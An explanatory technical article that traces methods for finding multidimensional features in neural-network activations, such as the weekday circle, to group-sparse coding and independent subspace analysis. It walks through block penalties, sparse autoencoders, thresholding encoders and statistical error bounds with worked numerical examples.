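# Group-sparse coding and independent subspace analysis as precedents for finding multidimensional features in neural networks

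## What a multidimensional feature is and what the older methods offer

Group-sparse coding and independent subspace analysis are statistical methods that describe data with small subspaces instead of single directions. Statisticians, signal-processing engineers and vision scientists developed them, mostly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, for problems ranging from regression with grouped variables to modelling cells in the visual cortex. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks now face a similar problem, because language models represent some features, such as the day of the week, in a plane or a slightly larger subspace, while the usual tools are designed to find single directions. Several teams have therefore built tools to find subspaces, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, explicitly trace theirs to the older literature.

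### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector for each token at each layer. Many vision models do the same for small patches of an image. Each of these vectors is an activation, written x, with dimension d. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model, d is 768, and in Mistral-7B it is 4,096.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. On the simplest hypothesis, every feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added an image network's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the result was close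 to the vector for a picture of both. Adding the pixels of two pictures did not have this effect.

A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model can presumably use many more than 768 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions. When a network was given five features and two dimensions, and the features were common, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored additional ones at angles other than 90 degrees. Storing more features than dimensions as overlapping directions is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps it.

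Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case of superposition. Two features, each present with probability p, share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so the network stores only their difference. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is right unless both are present, in which case they cancel. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% when p is 5%. The best linear decoder explains at most 50%, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once and on the decoder being nonlinear.

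### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

The feature directions in a trained network are unknown, so researchers estimate them from a large sample of activations. The estimate is a dictionary, a learned set of directions that can be combined in sparse sums (sums with few terms) to rebuild activations. A dictionary with more than d directions is overcomplete.

The standard tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder computes, in one pass, a list of numbers a_1, a_2, … from x, most of them zero; these are the latents. Its decoder multiplies each latent by that latent's one direction d_j and adds up the results. In the classical version, training minimises

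½‖x − Σ a_j d_j‖² + λ Σ |a_j|

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second charges for every unit of latent activity. Sizes are large. In a comparison on GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, used dictionaries of 24,576 directions, 32 for every dimension of the activation, with about 120 latents active per token.

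A latent with one direction can only produce points along one line. If a feature moves around a circle and the SAE can activate only one latent for it at a time, the dictionary needs a separate direction for every stretch of the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of directions must grow at least in inverse proportion to the allowed error. If two latents can be active together, with positive or negative values, two directions are enough. An SAE could reconstruct the seven weekdays perfectly with seven latents, one per day. This is called splitting, because one feature is spread over several latents. Nothing in the code would then show that the seven latents belong together or that Sunday is next to Monday.

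### The block model

The remedy is to let the unit of the dictionary be a block: b directions that switch on or off together. (Statisticians say "group".) The model of an activation becomes

x = Σ z_g D_g + ε, with the sum running over the active blocks g.

Here D_g is a b × d matrix whose rows are the directions of block g, z_g is a list of b numbers called the block's code, and ε is noise, the part of the activation that the blocks leave unexplained. The dictionary has G blocks, of which s are active in any one activation, with s much smaller than G. Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionary for GPT-2 Small has G = 4,096, b = 6 and s = 20. The model adds points from several subspaces to form one activation, whereas subspace clustering methods assume that each data point lies in exactly one subspace.

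For example, a block with b = 2 can represent the weekdays using two perpendicular directions of length one. Monday is at angle 0 in the plane they span, Tuesday is a seventh of a turn further at 51.4°, Wednesday is at 102.9°, and so on through Sunday. For a token that mentions Tuesday with strength 2, the code is 2 × (cos 51.4°, sin 51.4°), or about (1.25, 1.56). For a token that has nothing to do with weekdays, the code is (0, 0). The length of z_g, the block norm, shows whether the text mentions a weekday and how strongly, and the angle shows which weekday it is. Fel and colleagues point out that these two quantities call for different treatment. Sparsity should apply to the choice of blocks, since most features are absent most of the time, but there is no reason to prefer codes with many zeros inside an active block, because Tuesday is no more complex than Monday even though its code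 needs both coordinates.

The choice of Monday as angle 0 was arbitrary. If we rotate the two directions within their plane until the first points at Tuesday, Tuesday's code becomes (2, 0), but the vector that the block adds to x does not change. In general, for any rotation Q of the block, the code z_g Qᵀ with the directions Q D_g gives the same product as z_g with D_g, because QᵀQ is the identity. No amount of data can therefore determine which basis is the true one. The subspace is the unit, and a single coordinate of a block's code has no meaning by itself. Rotation preserves the norm of each code and the angles between codes.

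This affects how a dictionary should be designed. An SAE usually passes each latent through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Applying a ReLU to the coordinates of the weekday block would leave only Monday and Tuesday unchanged, because they are the only days with no negative coordinate. Fel and colleagues therefore use only the norm of each block in their selection rules. To interpret what a block has learned, they collect the vectors it contributes over many inputs and run a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation. This gives a basis that arguably reflects the data.

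### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two unrelated directions span a plane, so the existence of a plane is no evidence for a two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave the definition that later work mostly starts from. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a point in a small space to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space divides the coordinates into two parts, u and v, for which at least one of these conditions holds:

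- The distribution is separable: u and v are statistically independent, p(u, v) = p(u)p(v).
- The distribution is a mixture of pieces that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because v is constant there.

A multidimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can turn it into either a separable feature, whose parts are independent, or a mixture. Latitude and longitude might be separable. A code with one axis per dog breed, only one of them nonzero at a time, is a mixture. A multidimensional normal distribution is always reducible because a rotation can make its coordinates independent.

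Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, and Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between u and v over all rotations, that is, the information the two parts still share when they are as close to independent as a rotation can make them. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin band around a line (in higher dimensions, a hyperplane). For seven equally common days at the corners of a regular heptagon, the separability index is just under two bits, so the coordinates stay strongly dependent under every rotation. The mixture index is 2/7, because a thin band catches at most two corners. If the network had given each day its own axis, six of the seven days would lie at zero on any one axis, and the mixture index would be 6/7. The circle is therefore a much better candidate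 for an irreducible feature, though a continuous ring would be better still because its mixture index would be lower.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues clustered the directions of existing SAEs by similarity and examined what each cluster reconstructed on its own. In GPT-2 Small they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle, and in Mistral-7B they found the days and months. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was a general intensity that also set the radius, so the shape resembles a cone more than a flat ring. They found few other interpretable multidimensional features and could not tell whether their method had missed them or few existed. Their definition is purely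 statistical, so a feature can meet it without the network using its geometry.

Later work has confirmed the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, recovered it for weekdays and months in Llama-3.1-8B, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, worked with the weekday circle in that model, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. It is less certain that models use the circle. Intervening on the day and month circles does change a model's calendar answers, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February.

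Gupta and colleagues found that neighbouring days in Llama lie between 44 and 60 degrees apart, close to the 51.4 degrees of even spacing, but the arcs between them seem to be empty. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early" and "very late" push a day towards its neighbours and thought the angle might track time continuously. In the newer experiments, the hour of the day moved the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant words about the weather did, and steering an activation halfway to the next day left the model's predicted hour unchanged. The angle in a weekday block is therefore best treated as having seven discrete values. The norm carries information beyond whether the feature is present. When a prompt gave two days equal probability, the activation kept the direction of one day but moved towards the centre, with a radius 21 to 27% smaller than for a prompt that specified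 a single day.

The surrounding text also shifts the activations for all seven days by the same vector. The scatter within a single weekday is 0.65 of the ring's radius before subtracting this shift and 0.23 after. The block model can explain the shift, since other active blocks that overlap the weekday plane would produce one. Because of the shift, projecting a raw activation onto the weekday plane is a poor way to read the weekday, even if the plane is known exactly.

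### The older methods and what separates them from this problem

Building or evaluating a dictionary of blocks requires a series of choices, and methods already exist for making most of them.

- Which penalty makes whole blocks vanish? Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, extended the lasso, a regression method that drives single coefficients to zero, so that it selects or discards variables by the group.
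- Which groups are worth having? Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, proved that the group lasso beats the plain lasso when the signal is strongly group-sparse and the groups suit the data.
- Which blocks are active in a given signal? Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, showed that one can find them if no two blocks of a known dictionary overlap too much.
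- Which subspaces does the data contain? Independent subspace analysis learns them by making the norms of the projections as independent as possible, as Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, did with photographs. Topographic ICA arranges single components on a map instead, slowness methods draw on the order of the data in time, and Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, state when one can find single components first and group them afterwards.
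- Which data points share a subspace? This is subspace clustering, for which Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, rebuild each point from a few of the others.

Applying these methods to the activations of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, differs from their earlier uses in two ways. First, the features outnumber the dimensions. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images* reduced patches of photographs to 160 dimensions and learned 40 subspaces of 4 dimensions each. Since 40 × 4 = 160, the directions form an invertible system, so every patch has exactly one code, which can be found by matrix multiplication. With 4,096 blocks of 6 directions in 768 dimensions, infinitely many codes rebuild the same activation, and finding a sparse one requires a search or an encoder trained to estimate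 it.

The groups in a neural network are also unknown. In a regression the analyst often knows them, because the variables in a group are, for example, the levels of one categorical factor. The recovery results of Eldar and colleagues are closer to the network case in that they allow more directions than dimensions, but they assume that the dictionary and its division into blocks are known. Independent subspace analysis learns the subspaces, though Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose their size, 4, in advance. For a transformer, the number of blocks, the size of each and the directions in it all have to be inferred from the activations, and the sizes probably differ between features.

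## Choosing a penalty that switches whole blocks on or off

Suppose we already have a dictionary divided into blocks and want to find the code of one activation. Many codes can rebuild the activation, so we usually choose one by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty computed from the code. The penalty determines whether single coordinates or whole blocks are set to zero.

### Three penalties

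Let z = (z_1, …, z_G) hold the codes of all blocks, and let D stack their directions, so that the reconstruction is zD. Three penalties matter here:

- The l1 norm, Σ |z_i|, adds the absolute values of all bG coordinates. The lasso and the classical SAE use it.
- The mixed norm l2,1, Σ ‖z_g‖, adds the lengths of the block codes.
- The counting version, l2,0, is the number of blocks whose code is not zero.

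The group lasso uses l2,1. For one activation it minimises

½‖x − zD‖² + λ Σ √b ‖z_g‖

Yuan and Lin credit this type of penalty to Bakin, who proposed it in 1999. The factor √b matters when blocks differ in size. Random noise in b dimensions has a length of about √b times its standard deviation, so without the factor a large block would pass a given threshold by chance more often than a small one. Huang and Zhang argue that the group lasso still favours large groups, and that adjusting the weights does not fix this in theory. When blocks are the same size, the factor is a constant, and from here on λ absorbs it.

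In a block with two perpendicular directions, the codes (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, and rotating the block's basis by 53 degrees changes one into the other. The l2,1 penalty is 5 for both codes, but the l1 penalty is 5 for the first and 7 for the second. The l1 penalty is therefore lower for features that happen to lie along a basis direction, even though the choice of basis was arbitrary. Yuan and Lin objected to the lasso in regression for the same reason, because describing the same factor with a different set of perpendicular variables could change which factors the lasso selected. The lasso also selected variables one at a time and often kept more factors than necessary.

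The shapes of the penalties explain where the zeros appear. When a code has one block of two coordinates and another of one, the codes whose penalty equals 1 form a surface in three dimensions. For l1 this surface is an octahedron with corners on all three axes, and solutions tend to land on its corners and edges, where single coordinates are zero. For l2,1 it is a pair of cones joined at their bases. The first block is zero at the two tips, and the second block is zero on the sharp circular rim. Because the rim is round, no angle within the first block has an advantage. The Euclidean length of the whole code gives a sphere, which has no sharp places and produces no zeros.

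### The block soft-threshold

To see what l2,1 does to a code, consider one block on its own. Let u be the code we would choose without a penalty, and look for the z that minimises

½‖z − u‖² + θ‖z‖

The function that takes u to this minimum is the proximal operator of the penalty. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) finds it by reducing the problem to a single number. Fix the length of z at r. The penalty is then constant, and the distance to u is smallest when z points the same way as u, so z = r u/‖u‖. What remains is to minimise ½(r − ‖u‖)² + θr over r ≥ 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives r = ‖u‖ − θ, or r = 0 if that would be negative. The result is the block soft-threshold:

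sh_θ(u) = max(1 − θ/‖u‖, 0) · u

The proximal operator of the l2 norm shortens the code by θ without changing its direction, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than θ. Since the l2,1 penalty is a sum of l2 norms over blocks that share no coordinates, we can apply this operator to each block separately.

For u = (3, 4) and θ = 2, the group penalty multiplies the vector by 0.6, which reduces its length from 5 to 3 and gives (1.8, 2.4), still at an angle of 53 degrees. The l1 penalty instead subtracts 2 from each coordinate, which gives (1, 2) and moves the angle to 63 degrees. With θ = 3, the l1 result is (0, 1), at 90 degrees. If this were the weekday block, a code that started almost exactly at Tuesday (51.4 degrees) would now be closer to Wednesday (102.9 degrees).

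Some penalties on blocks change the angle. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010) also covers a group lasso that penalizes the largest absolute coordinate in each block instead of the block's length. This penalty also switches off whole blocks, but with θ = 2 it changes (3, 4) into (2.5, 2.5), which moves the angle to 45 degrees.

### From a threshold to an encoder

The blocks of an overcomplete dictionary overlap, so we cannot threshold each one once and stop. The proximal gradient method starts from z = 0 and repeats three operations:

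1. Compute the residual x − zD, the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained.
2. Compare the residual with every direction and move the code accordingly: u = z + μ(x − zD)Dᵀ.
3. Apply the block soft-threshold with θ = μλ to each block of u, which gives the new z.

The step size μ must be no larger than 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DDᵀ. *Improved error rates for sparse (group) learning with Lipschitz loss functions* (2019) explains this limit by replacing the error term with a simpler quadratic that touches it at the current code and lies above it everywhere else. Minimising this quadratic plus the penalty gives exactly the thresholding step, so the true objective never rises.

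A small example shows how repeated passes switch off a block that the first pass wrongly activates. Let x be 5 times a unit direction in block A, and let block B contain a unit direction whose cosine with that direction is 0.6. The other directions in both blocks are perpendicular to these two and don't affect the result. With λ = 2 and μ = 0.625, the first pass gives block A a code of length 1.88 and block B one of length 0.63, although B contributed nothing to x. On the second pass, the residual no longer contains what A already explains, and B falls to 0.16. On the third, B reaches zero, while A rises towards its final value of 3.

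The first pass computes z = sh_μλ(μxDᵀ), a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, which is the form of an encoder layer. The Group Lasso featurizer of Fel and colleagues uses this layer, but replaces μDᵀ with a trained matrix and bias and trains a threshold for each block. It makes only one pass per activation, so it can't remove a block like B in a later pass. The trained matrix and thresholds have to prevent such errors instead.

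Once the loop converges, the solution satisfies two conditions that Yuan and Lin state for the group lasso. For an inactive block, the vector of inner products between the residual and the block's directions has length at most λ. For an active block, that vector has length exactly λ and points the same way as the block's code. The first condition also gives a starting point for choosing λ, which is the value above which the solution is zero everywhere. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) explains that such a value exists for norms in general. For l2,1 it is the largest ‖xD_gᵀ‖ over all blocks.

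### Why single directions multiply

Dalili and Mahdavi prove two results about what happens to a multidimensional feature when the units of the dictionary are single directions. The first is geometric. Suppose the feature contributes vectors of length t in a subspace of dimension m, and the SAE may use at most q of its directions for any one of them, with q smaller than m. To keep every error below ε, the dictionary needs at least

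N ≥ C (t/ε)^((m − q)/q)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. The proof compares areas on a sphere. Any q directions span a subspace, and the points of the sphere that lie within ε of it form a band whose area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(m − q). N directions provide at most qN^q such bands. If the bands are to cover the feature, their total area must be at least the feature's own, and solving for N gives the bound.

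For a six-dimensional feature, reducing the allowed error by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by 100,000 if one direction may be active, by 100 if two may be, and by 10 if three may be. If six may be active, the bound does not grow, because six directions can rebuild the feature exactly.

The bound applies only if the feature fills at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. Seven separate weekdays do not, and neither does a thin curve winding through three dimensions. The bound also requires q to be smaller than m. An SAE with 120 active latents per token can use six of them for one feature, so the theorem does not imply that it must split that feature. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that also contain noise and other features, but this version requires the total number of active latents to be below m.

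In their synthetic experiment, a top-k SAE explained much less of a 16-dimensional feature's variance when fewer latents could be active. Each 768-dimensional activation was the sum of four features from a set of 256, whose dimensions ranged from 1 to 16, and the SAE reconstructed these activations from a dictionary of 4,096 directions. With 64 active latents, the contributions to a 16-dimensional feature came mainly from about 32 directions, and the SAE explained 93% of the feature's variance. With 32 active latents, the contributions came from about 647 directions, and the SAE explained 47%. Four-dimensional features used about eight directions at both settings. A dictionary of blocks, also limited to 32 active latents, captured the 16-dimensional subspaces with about two blocks of eight directions each and explained 83% of the variance.

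The second result is that l1 favours additional directions even when the dictionary already contains a basis for the feature. The code (3, 4) with λ = 2 illustrates it:

- With the two basis directions alone, the best code is (1, 2) and the residual is (2, 2). The reconstruction error costs 4 and the penalty 6, a total of 10.
- If the dictionary also has a direction pointing exactly at (3, 4), the best code uses only that direction, with a value of 3. The error costs 2 and the penalty 6, a total of 8.

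The second dictionary spans the same plane as the first but has a lower loss. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature spread evenly over the whole sphere of radius t, with λ below t/√m. They prove that adding any unit direction inside the subspace to the basis lowers the average loss, unless it is a basis direction or its opposite. They also show that a dictionary made of a basis and spare copies of its directions is not a local minimum, because turning a copy by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss. Gradient descent on this loss therefore has a downhill path from the basis towards a split feature.

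The block penalty removes this incentive. With l2,1 the code (3, 4) becomes (1.8, 2.4), and the total is 2 + 6 = 8, the same as with a dedicated direction. The total is also 8 for every other code of length 5. The residual has length 2, which equals λ, so its inner product with any unit direction is at most λ, and adding a direction to the dictionary would not lower the total.

The proof covers l1 with the best possible code for each activation. Dalili and Mahdavi say that it proves nothing about top-k gates, which keep a fixed number of latents without penalizing their size. This limits the result considerably, because top-k and its variants are the main baselines in their experiments. If a top-k gate allows two latents for the plane, the basis reconstructs (3, 4) exactly, and adding a third direction does not improve the reconstruction.

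For top-k, Fel and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that covering a feature with many local directions becomes better as the budget of latents tightens. Features share a fixed number of latents, and representing one faithfully takes as many latents as it has dimensions, whereas a direction dedicated to a small region of it takes only one. They suggest that this explains why SAEs trained on InceptionV1, an image classifier, use separate latents for curves of different orientations. The synthetic experiment also fits the argument, though its poor reconstruction at the smaller budget suggests that the SAE failed to represent the largest features at all.

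### A probabilistic argument for counting blocks

Fel and colleagues derive l2,0 from assumptions about how activations arise. They assume that each block is off with probability 1 − π and that, when it is on, its code is uniformly distributed over a b-dimensional ball of radius R. This is called a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability concentrated at zero and the slab is the uniform distribution over the ball. The activation is the sum of the blocks' contributions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each dimension.

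The most probable code given x minimises the negative logarithm of its posterior probability. The noise contributes ‖x − zD‖²/2σ². A block that is off contributes −log(1 − π), and a block that is on contributes −log π + log vol, where vol is the volume of the ball. Wherever an active code lies in the ball, it contributes the same amount, so the prior depends only on how many blocks are on. Dropping constants and multiplying by σ² gives

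½‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖_2,0, with λ = σ² log( ((1 − π)/π) · vol )

A block is therefore worth switching on if it reduces the squared error by more than 2λ. When the blocks do not overlap, this means keeping a code unchanged if it is longer than √(2λ) and discarding it otherwise.

For example, suppose blocks are on 1% of the time, lengths are measured in units of σ and R = 10. Then λ is 7.6 for a single direction, 10.3 for a block of two and 20.1 for a block of six, so the code has to be longer than 3.9, 4.5 and 6.3 respectively to switch the block on. Larger blocks have larger penalties, as Fel and colleagues point out, but the penalty for a block of six is far smaller than the total of 45.5 for six separate directions. These figures depend on the unit of length, because the formula compares a probability at zero with a density elsewhere. For small R, the volume of the ball can shrink as b grows.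 The derivation is therefore better evidence for the form of the penalty than for any particular λ.

The penalty's form also depends on the slab. Fel and colleagues note that a Gaussian slab adds a term for the squared length of active codes, and that a distribution falling off exponentially with the block norm leads to l2,1. Choosing l2,0 over l2,1 therefore means assuming that long codes are as plausible as short ones. Both penalties depend only on each block's norm, which is necessary if rotating a block's basis is to leave the penalty unchanged.

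The derivation also excludes a ReLU inside a block. A ReLU makes the codes non-negative, so a block can only produce non-negative combinations of its directions, which form a cone. The cone covers a quarter of the plane for two perpendicular directions and one sixty-fourth of the subspace for six. Other blocks must represent the points outside the cone, so the ReLU splits the subspace across several blocks, which the block structure was meant to prevent.

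### Soft thresholds and hard gates

Minimising l2,0 exactly is NP-hard in general. With 4,096 blocks and 20 active, there are more than 10^53 possible sets of active blocks. Replacing l2,0 with l2,1 makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Another option is the block top-k gate, which keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. Fel and colleagues compare three designs. The Group Lasso featurizer uses the soft threshold, and the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions use the gate. The Vanilla version trains its encoder and decoder freely, while the Grassmannian version keeps the directions in each block perpendicular and of length one, and encodes with the transpose of the decoder.

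The main disadvantage of l2,1 is that it shrinks every active code, including those that are clearly not noise. Huang and Zhang, who prove that grouping can reduce the number of samples needed, also call the resulting bias a fundamental drawback of the group lasso, because a λ large enough to suppress noise also distorts the signal. A decoder can make up for some of the lost length by using longer directions, but it cannot restore the ratios between codes. For example, Gupta and colleagues found a smaller radius when a prompt left two weekdays equally likely. If the usual norm were 5 and the smaller one 3.9, a difference of 22%, a threshold of 2 would reduce them to 3 and 1.9, a difference of 37%. Anyone who wants to read the norm as a measure of strength or uncertainty has reason to prefer a gate, which leaves surviving codes unchanged.

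Theoretical results for single coefficients support the same conclusion. *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) notes that proximal gradient descent and iterative thresholding with a fixed number of coefficients run almost the same loop with different thresholding operators. It proves that soft thresholding and convex penalties such as l1 can fall short of the best achievable guarantee in the worst case. This result concerns iterative algorithms, so it applies only loosely to an encoder that makes one pass.

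A top-k gate activates k blocks for every token, whether five or fifty would suit the text at that point. A threshold lets the number vary but makes it harder to control. Fel and colleagues found λ awkward to tune to control the number of active blocks, and applied the penalty only while that number was above a target.

They also measured how much of each block the three designs use, on last-layer activations from DINOv3, a vision model with d = 768 in the version they studied. For each block, they computed how the variance of its codes is spread over perpendicular directions, and from this an effective rank, which is b if the spread is even and 1 if all the variance lies on one line. Utilization is the effective rank divided by b. At b = 16, it was about 17% (fewer than three dimensions) for the Group Lasso featurizer and between 60 and 66% (about ten dimensions) for the two designs with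 top-k gates.

Fel and colleagues attribute the Group Lasso featurizer's low utilization to convex shrinkage, which they think concentrates each block on a few directions. The threshold formula does not obviously have this effect, since it shortens a code equally in all directions. The designs with gates also differ from the Group Lasso featurizer in their training loss, not just their selection rule. Low utilization is not necessarily a fault. By another measure, which gives less weight to minor directions, the average block in DINOv3 has between two and four dimensions regardless of how many it is given, so a block that fills ten may be picking up material that does not belong to its feature. The Group Lasso featurizer's large blocks also left more of the activation unexplained, which is stronger evidence against it. In a test with known synthetic features, all three designs did about equally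 well.

### Limiting the dimensions inside a block

If features differ in dimension and all blocks have the same size, some blocks will have more directions than their features need. The standard statistical answer is the sparse-group lasso, which adds an l1 term to the l2,1 penalty so that the solution can drop whole blocks and also single coordinates within the blocks it keeps. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) credits it to Friedman and colleagues. It makes sense when the coordinates are individually meaningful. *Exact block-wise optimization in group lasso and sparse group lasso* (2010) gives the example of a group of related quantitative variables, where an analyst may well want to know which ones matter.

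In a learned block the coordinates have no such meaning, and the l1 term makes the penalty depend on the basis again. For example, the combined penalty can act on (3, 4) by subtracting 1 from each coordinate and then shortening the resulting vector by 1, which gives about (1.45, 2.17), at 56 degrees instead of 53. This is the same bias towards basis directions as with l1 alone, though milder, so adding dictionary directions inside the subspace can still lower the penalty somewhat.

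Dalili and Mahdavi limit each block's dimension without choosing a basis. They select blocks with a top-k gate and penalize the nuclear norm, or sum of singular values, of the matrix that maps an activation to a block's contribution. This matrix is the block's encoder followed by its decoder. The penalty tends to remove the weakest directions of the map, and rotating the block's basis leaves both the matrix and the penalty unchanged. They prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active block and a small enough penalty, every global minimum represents the feature with one block that spans exactly the feature's subspace.

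The penalty has only a partial effect when several features are present. In a synthetic test with features of one to eight dimensions and blocks of ten directions, it lowered the effective rank of blocks from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional features. The share of variance explained fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. Blocks for larger features had higher ranks, but blocks for one-dimensional features still used about four dimensions, so the rank of a trained block may overstate the dimension of its feature.

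## Deciding whether grouping helps, and what wrong groups cost

A block can have more directions than its feature needs, which leaves spare coordinates, or too few, which forces the feature to spread over several blocks. Statisticians have studied the harm from such mismatches in regression, where the blocks are fixed in advance. If the dictionary is known, finding the code of one activation is also a regression. The activation's d coordinates are the measurements, the dictionary's directions are the predictors, and the code is the list of coefficients to estimate.

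### Strong group sparsity

Suppose p coefficients are divided into G non-overlapping blocks, and r of the coefficients are nonzero. Huang and Zhang call the coefficients strongly group-sparse, with parameters s and k, if s blocks containing at most k coefficients in total cover all the nonzero ones. (They write g for s and m for G.) The number k includes any zeros in these blocks. If every coefficient in these blocks is nonzero, k equals r. If each block has three coefficients and only one is nonzero, k is 3r.

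With n measurements, the squared estimation error is at most of order

- (r ln p)/n for the lasso
- (k + s ln G)/n for the group lasso

Both formulas follow from how high a threshold must be to keep out noise. The largest of p normal noise values is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations, so the lasso needs a threshold about that high. The threshold also shrinks each of the r nonzero coefficients by a similar amount, which gives each a squared error of order ln p and a total of order r ln p. For the group lasso, the threshold must exceed the length of the noise vector in every inactive block. This length is about √b in a block of b coefficients, and the largest among G blocks is longer by at most about √(2 ln G). Its square is of order b + ln G, and summing over s active blocks gives k + s ln G. The logarithm comes from searching among many candidates, and it now appears once per active block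 instead of once per nonzero coefficient. But every coefficient in an active block now adds to the error, including those that are zero.

Huang, Zhang and Metaxas reach the same trade-off by counting bits in *Learning with Structured Sparsity* (2009). Identifying s active blocks takes s log₂(2G) bits, while identifying the same coefficients one by one takes about sb log₂ p bits. Encoding the coefficients' values takes further bits in proportion to the number of coefficients.

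In *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity*, Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2010) proved lower bounds on the lasso's error that, in some important cases, are greater than the upper bounds for the group lasso. This shows that the lasso is worse in those cases, which comparing two upper bounds could not do, since a better proof might lower the lasso's bound. They also proved that no estimator can improve on the group lasso's rate by more than a logarithmic factor for group-sparse signals in general.

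### Simulations with correct and incorrect blocks

Huang and Zhang tested the theory on signals with 512 coefficients, of which 64 were +1 or −1 and the rest zero. They took 192 random linear measurements, added a little noise, and chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation. The error is the distance between the estimated and true coefficients, divided by the length of the true ones. These are the results of single runs:

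| | Blocks of 4 that fit the signal | Blocks of 16 that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Active blocks | 16 of 128 | 16 of 32 |
| Coefficients covered (k) | 64 | 256 |
| Error of the group lasso | 0.042 | 0.669 |
| Error of the lasso | 0.344 | 0.362 |

Averages over 100 runs at each of several sample sizes showed the same pattern. The incorrect blocks are an extreme case because they cover 256 coefficients, but there are only 192 measurements. Least squares could not have recovered the coefficients even if the 16 active blocks were known.

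With the incorrect blocks, the error bounds would have wrongly favoured the group lasso. Ignoring constants, k + s ln G is 311 for the group lasso and r ln p is 399 for the lasso. Huang and Zhang's estimate of the number of measurements needed when there is little noise does better. It is of order k + s ln(G/s) for the group lasso and r ln(p/r) for the lasso, which gives 97 against 133 with the correct blocks and 267 against 133 with the incorrect ones. Small differences between such figures are therefore not a reliable guide to which method will do better.

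Grouping can also hurt when the blocks match the signal exactly but differ in size. In another experiment, Huang and Zhang divided the 512 coefficients into 32 large blocks and 32 blocks of one coefficient each, and made four blocks active. The group lasso did better than the lasso when all four were large and when two were large and two were single coefficients. It did worse when all four were single coefficients. Huang and Zhang attribute this to the group lasso's bias towards large blocks, which it penalizes less heavily.

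Milder errors in the grouping may do little harm. *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection* (2009) tested a penalty on the largest absolute coefficient in each block, with blocks formed by clustering the predictors. Its prediction errors were similar to or lower than the lasso's even when the number of clusters was 50% too small or too large. This is a weaker test than Huang and Zhang's, because a model can predict well without identifying the right coefficients. Predictors in the same cluster are probably also similar, so including a few too many would do less harm.

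The number of inactive blocks also matters. In the simulations of *Group Lasso for generalized linear models in high dimension* (2013), the group lasso usually included the relevant blocks, but it added more irrelevant variables than the lasso when the irrelevant blocks were numerous or large. When it selected the correct number of variables, they were very likely the right ones, so its main difficulty was deciding how many blocks to keep. In a dictionary with 16,384 blocks and 32 active, 16,352 blocks are irrelevant to any one activation.

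### The arithmetic for a dictionary

Suppose the blocks in that dictionary have three directions each, 49,152 in all. If every active feature fills its block, k and r are both 96, and the leading terms of the error bounds are

- 96 + 32 ln 16,384 ≈ 407 with blocks
- 96 ln 49,152 ≈ 1,037 with single directions

If each feature uses only one dimension, and the dictionary has a direction along it, r falls to 32. The figure for single directions is then 32 ln 49,152 ≈ 346, while the figure for blocks is still 407, so the plain lasso does better. The formulas for the number of measurements give the same ranking. The number for blocks is 296 in both cases, while the number for single directions is 599 with three-dimensional features and 235 with one-dimensional ones.

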